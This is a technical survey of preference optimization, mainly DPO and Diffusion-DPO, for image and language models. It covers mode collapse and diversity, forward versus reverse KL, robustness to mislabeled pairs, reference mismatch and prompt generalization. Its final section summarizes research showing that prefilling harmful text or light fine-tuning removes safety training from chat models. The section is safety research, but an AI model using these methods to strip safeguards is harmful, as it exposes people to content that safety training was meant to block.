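Some loss of diversity is what the training objective asks for. DPO's theoretical optimum reweights the reference model's outputs by exp(r/β). Suppose the reference model produces three outputs equally often, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0:

| | Reward 1 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0 | Effective number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.0 |
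| Optimum at β = 1 | 44% | 40% | 16% | 2.8 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.003% | 1.8 |
| Optimum at β = 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 1.0 |

The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which is the number of equally likely outputs that would be just as varied.

The training is meant to remove the worst output, but losing the output with a reward of 0.9 is harder to justify. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means that raters prefer the better of the two outputs only 52.5% of the time. At β = 1, the optimum keeps that ratio, giving the two outputs probabilities of 44% and 40%. At β = 0.1, a common value for language models, the ratio becomes 73 to 27.

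This calculation uses only probabilities and rewards, so it applies to both images and text. In Diffusion-DPO, however, β̄ does not correspond directly to the strength of the KL penalty, so the published settings are not enough to calculate the expected narrowing.

The optimum can be wider than the reference model's distribution, because training can make good outputs that used to be rare more common. Suppose the reference model produces one output 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rare one has a reward 2.2 points higher. At β = 1, the optimum produces both equally often. This fits Won and colleagues' argument that preference training sometimes needs to spread probability.

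### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective often has a solution with a single mode, so perfect optimization would still give uniform outputs. Their main tool is the ratio of two outputs' probabilities at the optimum:

log(p_opt(y₁) / p_opt(y₂)) = log(p_ref(y₁) / p_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

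If the reference model produces two outputs equally often, only the reward term affects their relative probability. The paper describes β = 0.001 as a common setting in reinforcement learning. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward output about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

If two outputs have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is usual in mathematics, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. A correct solution that the reference model rarely writes therefore stays just as rare relative to a common one, however weak the penalty.

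When two outputs differ in both reward and reference log-probability, β determines which one the trained model favors. In one simulation, one output had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95, and the other had 0.75 and −4.05. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β = 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.13, and the trained model's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

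The mathematics in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is sound, but the title is too broad, because a large enough β keeps several modes. The abstract of the conference version limits the claim to common settings, such as weak regularization or equal rewards. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same optimum that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because an exponential is never zero and every output that was possible under the reference model therefore remains possible. The two papers differ mostly in what they mean by mode collapse. In the table above, the worst output is still possible at β = 0.1, but it would appear about once in 30,000 samples.

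GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1.0 for both. All but one of the standard runs ended up producing a single answer, in most cases "1", which the original model already favored. The optimum of the training objective can't fully explain this. With equal rewards, it keeps the original ratio between the two answers, so any run that settled on "2" had moved away from that ratio.

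Training itself must therefore add to the narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. A likely mechanism is that the model generates its own training data, so training reinforces the more common answer more often, and a small lead grows. Offline DPO has no such feedback loop because its preference pairs stay the same as the model changes.

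The remedy in GX-Chen and colleagues' paper changes the reward. It picks one good output z as an anchor and gives every output y above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + β · (log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(y))

The second term compensates for how common y was, so all good outputs have the same probability at the optimum. Both kinds of model narrow, but this correction is much easier to apply to language models, which can compute log p_ref(y) exactly with almost no extra work. That quantity is intractable for a finished image, so an image version would have to rely on an ELBO or on the probabilities of the sampling steps.

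### What happens to text

GX-Chen and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues (2023), among others, as evidence that reinforcement learning after pretraining improves a language model's quality but reduces its diversity. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that standard preference optimization raised reward on creative tasks but often reduced variety significantly. The paper's own method, which lets the user define what counts as diverse, raised both reward and variety.

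The size of the loss of diversity depends on how it is measured. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward and tested the model on questions that allow many answers. RLOO, like GRPO, is a standard reinforcement learning method. The table also shows the two versions of their own method, which penalize opposite directions of the KL divergence.

| | Distinct word sequences | Diversity of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
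|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| Changed reward, reverse KL | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| Changed reward, forward KL | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

After standard training, the answers varied more in wording but less in meaning. The number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed relative to the standard error of about 0.25. Someone who measured only word sequences would conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more diverse. Even the changed reward, which is supposed to preserve variety, didn't restore the original diversity of meaning.

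### Forward and reverse KL

Much of the theoretical debate concerns the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. The forward KL from a target distribution to the model is an average over the target's outputs, and the reverse KL is an average over the model's:

forward: KL(p_target ‖ p_θ) = average over the target's outputs of log(p_target / p_θ)

reverse: KL(p_θ ‖ p_target) = average over the model's outputs of log(p_θ / p_target)

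Say the target is half photographs and half paintings, but the model makes a painting only once in a million pictures. The forward KL is 6.2 and grows without limit as paintings become rarer. The reverse KL is 0.69 and can't go any higher, because the model almost never generates the paintings that are missing. If the target instead has one painting in a million pictures and the model makes paintings half the time, the two values swap.

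Textbooks such as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describe forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking. The same book warns against reading these labels too simply, because reinforcement learning, which it associates with reverse KL, can move one mode towards the target without disturbing the others, and so may preserve more of what the model has already learned.

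Some accounts exaggerate the contrast between forward and reverse KL. *TMPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for diffusion models, says that reverse KL doesn't penalize collapse to one mode, but in the example above the penalty is 0.69. The paper also shows that if the forward KL is below δ, no output's probability is wrong by more than √(δ/2). This bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which also applies to reverse KL, so it doesn't distinguish the two.

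A more basic limitation is that the labels apply to models that can't match the target. GX-Chen and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Forward KL spread the curve over both peaks, and reverse KL placed it on one. With a more flexible distribution, either direction recovered both peaks. A large neural network is closer to the flexible case, though limited training may leave it far from the target.

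### Does Diffusion-DPO spread probability?

Li and colleagues built DMPO on the claim that Diffusion-DPO minimizes a forward KL divergence. They argue that this makes the model cover many human intentions without capturing any of them exactly, so the images come out blurry or diluted. DMPO instead minimizes the reverse KL divergence to concentrate on what people like most.

Their proof extends DPO from two pictures to K. A softmax over the rewards gives each picture's target share, and a softmax over the implicit rewards gives the model's share. The loss is the cross-entropy between these shares, which equals their forward KL plus a constant. As K grows, this KL becomes the forward KL between the complete distributions, provided the pictures come from the reference model. In the SD1.5 experiments, the training pictures came from other models, so this condition doesn't hold.

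The proof does not depend on denoising. Every step still works with texts and their exact probabilities in place of the noise paths, so DPO on language models minimizes a forward KL in the same sense. Li and colleagues themselves cite two earlier methods that use reverse KL to align language models. The argument therefore separates DPO from reinforcement learning and is not evidence of a difference between images and text.

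*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), however, describes DPO as using reverse KL and being mode-seeking. Both this and the forward-KL description can be correct, because they refer to different comparisons. DPO is derived from an objective whose penalty, KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref), is a reverse KL that compares the model with its starting point. The loss that fits the model to the raters' choices is a forward KL that compares the model with the objective's optimum. That optimum is the same narrowed distribution whichever KL is used to fit the model to it, so knowing that DPO minimizes forward KL doesn't tell us how wide the optimum is.

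The practical DMPO loss is also further from the theory than the name suggests. Let s be σ(−β̄Δ), the share that the model's implicit reward gives the preferred picture. The loss is

s · log(s / (1 − a)) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s) / a)

where a is a small constant, 0.01 in the main experiments. It reaches its minimum at s = 0.99. Swapping the direction of the KL would leave that minimum where it is, because with only two options a single number describes the whole distribution. What the direction changes is how strongly each pair pulls on the network along the way.

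The constant a may matter just as much. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO treats the label as certain and keeps increasing −β̄Δ without limit, whereas DMPO stops once it reaches about 4.6. Other methods with a finite target, such as IPO for text and Diffusion LAIR for images, have also done well. DMPO differs from Diffusion-DPO in both the stopping point and the direction of the KL, so comparing the two can't show which change helped.

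On three prompt sets, DMPO's pictures had a higher PickScore than Diffusion-DPO's in 69% to 74% of comparisons. But comparing DMPO with plain fine-tuning on the preferred pictures is a better test of the theory, since fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL most directly. DMPO beat fine-tuning on PickScore in 65% to 67% of comparisons, but only tied with it on HPS, at 47.5% to 51.3%. If forward KL inevitably produced diluted pictures, we would expect fine-tuning to lose on both scores.

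Li and colleagues also report greater diversity, even though their own theory predicts that reverse KL concentrates the output. Their automatic scores measure appeal and prompt match. In their user study, raters judged general preference, visual appeal and prompt match, and saw one picture per model for each prompt. None of this measures how much a model's pictures vary, so these results don't support the diversity claim.

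### Variety before and after Diffusion-DPO

Shekhar and colleagues provide the clearest measurement for Diffusion-DPO itself, with SD1.5 as the original model. For each of 500 prompts, they generated a base picture and ten more to compare with it. They computed the pixel difference and the structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

| | Pixel difference (higher is more varied) | Structural similarity (lower is more varied) |
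|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.375 | 0.210 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.374 | 0.241 |
| Diffusion-DPO with entropy reward | 0.430 | 0.206 |
| D3PO | 0.246 | 0.419 |
| SPO | 0.445 | 0.167 |

Diffusion-DPO made the pictures slightly more alike in structure, a change that the pixel difference doesn't show. D3PO, which trains online, made them much more alike on both measures. This fits the idea that a model's pictures become less varied when it trains on its own output. Diffusion-DPO may also have lost less variety because its training pictures came from several other models, which could have introduced new kinds of picture while the training suppressed old ones.

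Such measures can be misleading. SPO, which was also trained online and stopped improving early, looks like the most diverse model in the table, but pictures that go wrong in different ways also differ in their pixels. When Shekhar and colleagues added their entropy reward to SPO, the pixel difference fell slightly, though people rated the pictures as more diverse. The team concluded that the field needs a measure closer to human judgement.

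By contrast, Wang and colleagues, who proposed APO, report that DPO gradually degrades both quality and diversity, and that APO preserves diversity throughout training. The two accounts may differ because of the measures used or the length of training. Diffusion-DPO seems to cause a modest loss of diversity at most, but the evidence comes largely from one old model and from measures of pixels.

### One style for every prompt

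The strongest evidence of collapse in image models comes from online training. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) coined the term "preference mode collapse" for models that converge on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures. The paper also introduced DivGenBench, which measures this collapse using 3,200 prompts divided equally among faces, artistic styles, layouts and tones. The prompts explicitly specify the variety wanted, for example by naming one of 27 painting styles or including muted colors.

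Each group has its own measure:

- Face similarity is the average cosine similarity between the vectors that a face-recognition network computes for the generated portraits.
- Style coverage uses a reference collection of real paintings. It estimates what share of them would be the closest match to some generated picture if the model made unlimited pictures, and divides this by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings.
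- Layout variety compares the positions of objects in several pictures from one prompt. It is one minus the average overlap between matching objects.
- Tonal variety adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across pictures.

The team trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. DanceGRPO is an online reinforcement learning method like Flow-GRPO, SRPO passes the reward's gradient directly to the generator, and D²-Align is the team's own method.

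| | HPSv2.1 | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

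Flow-GRPO earned the highest reward but lost three quarters of the original model's style coverage. When twenty people judged which model's pictures best showed the requested variety of tones, they chose the original model 26.7% of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time. Adding CLIP score to the reward reduced the collapse. Flow-GRPO's style coverage was then 0.133, and its faces were about as varied as the original model's.

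Most of the benchmark tests whether a model's pictures still match different prompts, and only the layout measure compares pictures from the same prompt. A model loses diversity points when its pictures don't reflect the word "Cubism" in a prompt, though this could equally be called a failure to follow instructions. Flow-GRPO's GenEval score, which doesn't measure style, also fell from 0.663 to 0.517, so part of the apparent collapse is a general failure to follow prompts.

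D²-Align tries to correct the reward's bias towards glossy pictures. HPSv2.1 scores a picture by the cosine similarity between its vector and the prompt's. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an overly smooth picture. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they learn a vector b and shift the prompt's vector e with it:

e₊ = normalize(e + b), e₋ = normalize(e − b)

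shifted vector = e₋ + 1.5 · (e₊ − e₋)

First they freeze the generator and train b for 3,000 steps to raise the score of the generator's own pictures. Then they freeze b and train the generator for 20 steps on the corrected score.

The first stage doesn't explicitly address diversity or gloss. Training b on the original model's pictures may simply make the reward favor similar pictures, which would make the correction work somewhat like a KL penalty. The comparison is also uneven, because DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained for 300 steps and reached higher rewards, and a model that changes less has less opportunity to collapse. But stopping early wouldn't explain why D²-Align beat the original model on all four measures of variety. Chen and colleagues also report that adding the learned vector to DanceGRPO, without otherwise changing its training, reduced its collapse.

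This study did not test Diffusion-DPO, so its results show what online optimization of a learned reward can do to an image model, but not whether training on preference pairs has the same effect.

### Image models are narrow to begin with

The original FLUX.1-dev had a style coverage of 0.179, less than a fifth of what real paintings achieved. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (Bhat, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that the model produces very similar pictures even for a prompt as open as "a portrait photo of a woman". A preference-tuned model inherits this lack of diversity from its reference model, because the optimum preserves the reference model's relative probabilities for equally good outputs.

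Classifier-free guidance narrows the output further. At strength w, it samples approximately from

p(x | c) · (p(x | c) / p(x))^(w − 1)

The ratio in brackets is high for pictures that fit the prompt unusually well. The guided distribution has the same form as DPO's optimum, with prompt match as the reward and 1/(w − 1) in place of β. If one picture's ratio is twice another's, guidance at the common strength of 7.5 multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 90. Lower guidance gives more varied pictures, but they follow the prompt less closely.

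Shekhar and colleagues measured variety at this guidance strength before and after training. Guidance had already removed much of the variety that Diffusion-DPO could have removed, which may be one reason the change was so small. A fairer test would repeat the measurement at several guidance strengths and without guidance.

Low variety in the samples also doesn't prove that a model can't produce anything else. Bhat and colleagues got more varied pictures from FLUX.1-dev without any training by generating several together and pushing their internal features apart. They did this in the second of the network's 57 blocks and only during the noisiest fifth of the process, when the layout takes shape. *It's Never Too Late* does something similar by adjusting the starting noise of four pictures at a time. If such methods also restored the lost styles in a preference-tuned model, the training would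 have made those styles less likely without erasing them.

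## Robustness to bad labels, mismatched data and attempts to undo the training

This section covers four ways preference training can fail. Some labels may be wrong or contradict one another. The training pairs may look nothing like what the model itself produces. Users may write prompts unlike those in the training set. And someone may try to undo the training, with hostile prompts or by fine-tuning the model again. The evidence on bad labels is good for both diffusion models and language models. The evidence on mismatched data and new prompts comes mostly from image models, and the evidence on attempts to undo the training comes mostly from language models.

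### Wrong labels

Two teams ran nearly the same experiment, one on images and one on text. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) swapped the preferred and dispreferred picture in a random share of the Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs, then trained SD1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) did the same with 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The text study's win rate is how often a reward model scored the trained model's responses above those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels.

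| Labels flipped | Images: ImageReward | Images: PickScore | Text: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.15 | 20.58 | – |
| None | 0.16 | 21.05 | 50.0% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 20.91 | 45.9% |
| 20% | 0.00 | 20.83 | 41.7% |
| 30% | −0.05 | 20.72 | 34.5% |

The image model kept about 70% of its gains when 10% of the labels were flipped, half when 20% were flipped, and 30% when 30% were flipped. Two other scores fell by similar proportions. Even with 30% flipped, the model scored higher on all four measures than it did before training, though Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a "total deterioration". The text results don't show what share of its gains the Qwen model kept, because the comparison doesn't include the model before training. Both models got steadily worse as more labels were flipped, but it is unclear which is more sensitive to bad labels.

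Much of the decline is expected, because early in training every pair has about the same influence and each wrong label cancels a right one. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong, 1 − 2ρ of the signal remains, which is 80%, 60% and 40% at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The image model kept about 10 percentage points less than this at each rate. A likely reason is DPO's logistic weight, which is largest for pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. As the model learns the general pattern, these are increasingly the mislabeled pairs, so wrong labels gain influence. The same should happen in language models.

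Random flips may be easier to withstand than flips that depend on the pair. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a small model to choose which labels to flip based on properties of each pair, such as the length of the answers. After DPO on the HH_Golden dataset with no labels flipped, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters beat its starting point 87% of the time. With 10% of the labels flipped, it won only 34% of the time, so training had made it worse. It still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly, another case where ranking accuracy is a poor guide to what a model generates. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell from 67% to 56% with 20% of the labels flipped, but was 64% with 40% flipped. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop on HH_Golden to the dataset's preferred and rejected answers coming from very different distributions.

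Zhang and colleagues flipped image labels only at random, and they warn that real labeling errors may depend on how hard a pair is to judge. Their results could therefore understate the harm from bad labels.

### Finding the wrong labels

Several methods let the model question its labels during training. Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the reported preference, the method replaces p in the loss with

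w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, at w = ½ the pair has no effect, and at w = 0 the label is reversed. A penalty keeps w at 1 unless the model's ranking of the pair clearly contradicts the label. For images, Zhang and colleagues' Adaptive-DPO compares the model being trained with running averages of its earlier versions. It gives a pair less weight if these versions' rankings contradict the label and fluctuate.

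RW-DPO and Adaptive-DPO both did better with 30% of the labels flipped than Diffusion-DPO did with the original labels. RW-DPO won 55.1% of comparisons against the Diffusion-DPO model, and Adaptive-DPO scored 0.31 on ImageReward with SD1.5, compared with 0.16 for Diffusion-DPO. This may be because the original datasets already contain many bad labels. But plain fine-tuning on the preferred pictures also scored 0.31 on SD1.5. On SDXL without added flips, Adaptive-DPO had a smaller lead over Diffusion-DPO, 0.95 to 0.87.

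It is also doubtful that these methods work by finding the wrong labels. Luo and colleagues compared RW-DPO with PLC-DPO, an earlier text method that mixes each label with its reverse. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would, yet its average win rate was 54.0%, almost the same as RW-DPO's 54.1%. RW-DPO identified flipped labels more accurately, but it detected only about 30% of them and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the others.

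An older method, rDPO, corrects the whole loss for a known rate of label errors. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) reports that rDPO significantly outperforms DPO on text. In Luo and colleagues' tests, it recovered only part of the performance lost to flipped labels, with a win rate of 40.0% when 30% of labels were flipped. On SDXL with ordinary labels, Zhang and colleagues found rDPO nearly as good as their own method, with an ImageReward of 0.93.

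No method can find every wrong label if each pair has only one. Suppose that a label is as likely to be reversed as not, and that we know the true reward gap d between the two outputs. Luo and colleagues prove that the best possible guess about the label is still wrong with probability

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

When the rewards of two outputs differ by 1, 27% of honest choices go to the output with the lower reward. When they differ by 4, 2% do. These choices look exactly like mistakes. The result concerns only the labels, so it applies equally to text and images.

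### Conflicting preferences

Many surprising labels reflect disagreement between people rather than mistakes. Zhang and colleagues showed 25 people a pair of pictures from Pick-a-Pic for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen preferred the picture marked as the loser, and seven agreed with the label. The researchers argue that such disagreements matter more for images than for text, because people judge text by simpler criteria such as length or accuracy. This seems to underrate how complex judging text can be, since raters may also have to weigh accuracy against tone or brevity.

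A single rater can also be torn between two pictures if one is more beautiful and the other fits the prompt better. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Noisy Preferences* that reducing such a choice to one label gives Diffusion-DPO conflicting gradients. They scored the Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs with five automatic scorers, and all five agreed with the human label for only 176,999 of the 851,293 pairs (21%), according to the paper's project page.

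The other 79% aren't necessarily bad labels. If each scorer independently matched the human label 73% of the time, all five would match it for 21% of pairs. Scorers of this kind often have about that accuracy, so their errors alone could produce the figure. Their errors probably overlap, though, so the data may also contain some real conflict.

Semi-DPO trains the model first on the 21%, then has it relabel the rest where it is confident. On GenEval, which wasn't used to choose the pairs, it scored 47.3 with SD1.5, compared with 43.0 for Diffusion-DPO. With SDXL the difference was only 0.4 points. On another test of composition, SDXL did worse with Semi-DPO than with Diffusion-DPO on colour, shape and texture, but better on counting and complex prompts.

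Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViPO*, change the weighting instead. Their Poly-DPO adds α · (1 − p) to the loss, where p is again the model's probability for the reported preference. This multiplies DPO's usual weight of 1 − p by 1 + αp. They found α = 8 best for Pick-a-Pic v2:

| p | DPO | Poly-DPO, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (model disagrees with the label) | 0.90 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 (undecided) | 0.50 | 2.50 |
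| 0.9 (model agrees) | 0.10 | 0.82 |

Under DPO, pairs with p = 0.1 have nine times the weight of pairs with p = 0.9. Under Poly-DPO they have only twice the weight, and the pairs the model is undecided about have the most. This should limit the damage from bad labels, but it also keeps weight on pairs the model already ranks correctly, which *Linear-DPO* recommends for an unrelated reason. Poly-DPO's good results could come from either effect, so they don't show that conflicting labels were the problem.

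Li, Wu and colleagues also found evidence for this when they built a new dataset of a million image pairs, using newer generators and labels from vision-language models. The best α on this dataset was close to zero, the value at which the method becomes ordinary DPO. They conclude that clean data make the correction unnecessary. However, the SD1.5 model in this test had already been fine-tuned on good examples, so the labels were not the only difference.

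### Smoothed preferences

Instead of deciding which labels to trust, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, drop the all-or-nothing label. Their method is called SmPO. PickScore rates both pictures, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred picture, whatever the human rater chose. The two scores, rescaled so that the whole dataset spans a range of 1, go through a softmax to give the preferred picture's probability P. The method then multiplies the term inside DPO's logistic function by

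γ · (2P − 1), with γ = 10

A pair with equal scores gets a factor of zero and has no effect on training. When the scores differ by about a fifth of the range, the factor reaches 1 and the pair is treated as in ordinary DPO.

SmPO also replaces the forward process with an inverted path. The ablation on SD1.5 adds these changes one at a time:

| | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
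| Diffusion-DPO | 21.29 | 25.11 | 0.195 |
| With inversion | 21.72 | 28.71 | 0.761 |
| With more accurate inversion | 21.87 | 29.01 | 0.778 |
| With smoothed preferences as well | 22.08 | 29.31 | 0.885 |

Smoothing accounts for 27% of the total gain in PickScore, which also supplied the labels, but only 7% of the gain in HPSv2.1. Inversion appears to account for most of the improvement. Other differences in training may have contributed, though, because the matched comparison in *Inversion-DPO* found no PickScore gain from inversion on SD1.5. The ablation measures quality on ordinary data, so it doesn't show how well smoothing would protect a model from deliberately flipped labels.

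A cruder form of smoothing for text treats every label as slightly uncertain. In Luo and colleagues' tests, this did worse than plain DPO: with 30% of labels flipped, it won 29.9% of comparisons, while DPO won 34.5%. But Xu, Ye and colleagues found that it remained effective on UltraFeedback, where Pythia's win rate stayed between 66% and 68% at every flip rate. SmPO instead smooths each pair according to its own score gap, but these papers don't test the two approaches on the same kind of model.

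### Training pairs unlike the model's own output

DPO measures every change from the reference model, which is a problem if the preferred pictures look nothing like what that model makes. Suppose the reference model draws one cartoon for every billion photographs, and the preferred pictures are all cartoons. At DPO's theoretical optimum, cartoons become as common as photographs only if their reward is higher by β · log(10⁹), or about 21β. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) call this gap between the model and the data "reference mismatch" in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*. Lowering β would let the model move further from the reference, but they argue that it also tends to reduce output quality.

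Their method, MaPO, removes the reference model. Writing e_w and e_l for the trained model's own denoising errors on the preferred and dispreferred pictures, the loss is

loss = e_w − (1/β) · log σ( φ(e_w) − φ(e_l) )

φ(e) = ( e / (exp(e) − 1) )^β

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred picture. It always pushes that picture's error down, which directly counteracts likelihood displacement. The second term widens the gap between the two pictures' scores. A picture's score, φ, is close to 1 when its error is near zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows, so the two scores can never differ by more than 1. Once the dispreferred picture's error is large, φ is nearly flat, and raising the error further gains little.

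Hong, Paul and colleagues tested MaPO on SDXL in five tasks. They estimated the mismatch in each by comparing the model's pictures with the training pictures in DINOv2's embedding space. From least to most mismatch, the results were:

- **General preferences.** On Pick-a-Pic prompts, MaPO scored 31.2 on HPSv2.1 and Diffusion-DPO 31.1. Their PickScores were equal, but MaPO's aesthetic score was higher, at 6.34 to 6.03.
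- **Cultural representation.** Training on pictures of East Asian people improved both methods' results, though Diffusion-DPO improved more slowly.
- **Safe generation.** MaPO's lead was larger, and plain fine-tuning on the safe pictures made the model gradually worse.
- **Cartoon style.** MaPO had its largest lead over Diffusion-DPO here. After training on the same 5,000 pairs, it drew a landscape as a cartoon, while Diffusion-DPO didn't properly apply the style.
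- **Personalization.** This task teaches the model to draw one particular object, such as someone's dog. MaPO's pictures had a similarity of 89.5 to the target, against 84.7 for DreamBooth and 89.1 for DCO, two specialized methods.

MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO grew with the mismatch, as expected from the argument. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and MaPO has a fine-tuning term that Diffusion-DPO lacks. Adding that term to Diffusion-DPO would show how much of the lead comes from dropping the reference model. DCO uses a reference model and nearly matched MaPO on the task with the greatest mismatch, so a reference model need not be a serious handicap. A more certain benefit is efficiency, since MaPO took 14.5% less time to train than Diffusion-DPO and needed less memory.

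Reference-free methods appeared first in language models. ORPO scores each answer by its log-odds under the model being trained, and SimPO by its log-probability. Hong, Paul and colleagues cite several studies in which mismatched data also hurt DPO on text, so the problem isn't specific to images. Dropping the reference doesn't reliably protect against wrong labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues found that with 40% of labels flipped, SimPO had a lower win rate than DPO on Llama-3.1-8B (39% against 56%) but a higher one on Mistral-7B (45% against 35%). None of these papers varies the mismatch by equal steps in both a language model and an image model, which a direct comparison would require.

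Developers can also reduce the mismatch by fine-tuning the model on good examples before preference training, as is standard for language models. In *ViPO*, fine-tuning raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.80, and Poly-DPO then raised it to 0.83. But fine-tuning lowered FLUX.1-dev's accuracy at rendering text from 0.49 to 0.21, before Poly-DPO raised it to 0.69.

### Prompts outside the training set

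Image models keep most of their gains on new prompts when the test measures general appeal. Li, Wu and colleagues trained SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 and tested it on four prompt sets, two of them from Pick-a-Pic. The table shows the gain in ImageReward over the original model on three of these sets.

| | Pick-a-Pic test prompts | HPDv2 | PartiPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | +0.212 | +0.199 | +0.158 |
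| Poly-DPO | +0.594 | +0.577 | +0.542 |

Diffusion-DPO kept 75% of its gain on PartiPrompts, and Poly-DPO kept 91%. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also reports better quality than earlier methods on challenging and unseen prompts. Its method combines fixed examples of good pictures with dispreferred pictures the model generates during training.

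GenEval is a harder test of generalization because it measures accuracy, whereas Pick-a-Pic's labels reflect general preference. Diffusion-DPO raised SD1.5's score only from 42.3 to 43.0, and SDXL's from 55.6 to 58.0. SD1.5 became slightly worse at giving each object its own colour, and SDXL at colours in general. SDXL trained with MaPO scored 52.8, below the original model, though Li, Wu and colleagues took this result from another paper.

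In the SmPO paper, Lu and colleagues also found that MaPO lowered SDXL's CLIP score, a measure of prompt match, on both HPDv2 and PartiPrompts, while Diffusion-DPO raised it. MaPO again had a higher aesthetic score than Diffusion-DPO but scored lower on PickScore and HPSv2.1, although the two had been about equal in the MaPO paper's own evaluation. Removing the reference model may therefore make a new look easier to learn but make the model follow prompts somewhat less closely.

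Unwanted biases can also carry over to new prompts. Lu and colleagues observed that gender stereotypes in Pick-a-Pic v2 may lead a model to draw overly feminized figures when the prompt doesn't mention gender. A higher preference score wouldn't reveal this, since the scoring model may have learned the same bias.

The original DPO paper includes a small test of this kind for text. Rafailov and colleagues gave news articles to models trained to summarize forum posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones up to 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO. DPO kept its lead over PPO on a new kind of text, but the test doesn't measure how much of its improvement over the original model survived.

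### Attempts to undo the training

Safety training in language models is easy to weaken. Qi and colleagues showed that forcing a model to start its response with harmful text bypasses much of this training, and that a little further fine-tuning on harmful examples removed most of a Llama 2 chat model's safety behavior. Preference training can also weaken safety by accident, as when likelihood displacement made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse less often.

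MaPO's evaluation included a safe image-generation task, in which each training pair ranked a safe picture above an unsafe one. Two vision-language models rated the safety of the trained model's pictures on ordinary test prompts. MaPO kept improving with more training pairs and outperformed Diffusion-DPO. One prompt asked for an oil painting of women in a particular painter's style and contained nothing explicit. SDXL still produced an unsafe picture, Diffusion-DPO changed it very little, and MaPO drew the women fully clothed. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) bases its safety training on Diffusion-DPO.

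The MaPO test shows that preference pairs can make accidental harm less common. It provides little evidence about what happens when a user tries to get a harmful picture, or whether the reduction lasts through later fine-tuning. The language model results come from those conditions, so we can't compare the findings from both to judge which kind of model is more robust.

Safety training could be more or less robust in image models than in language models. A chat model can learn to refuse, and the first few tokens of its response largely determine whether it does. An image model trained on these pairs learns to draw something else, and Diffusion-DPO trains it at every noise level, so its safe behaviour may depend less on the first steps. However, raising the denoising error on unsafe pictures doesn't necessarily remove the features needed to draw them. In language models, DPO left the neurons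 that promote toxic words in place. If the same is true of image models, a little fine-tuning could bring the old behaviour back.

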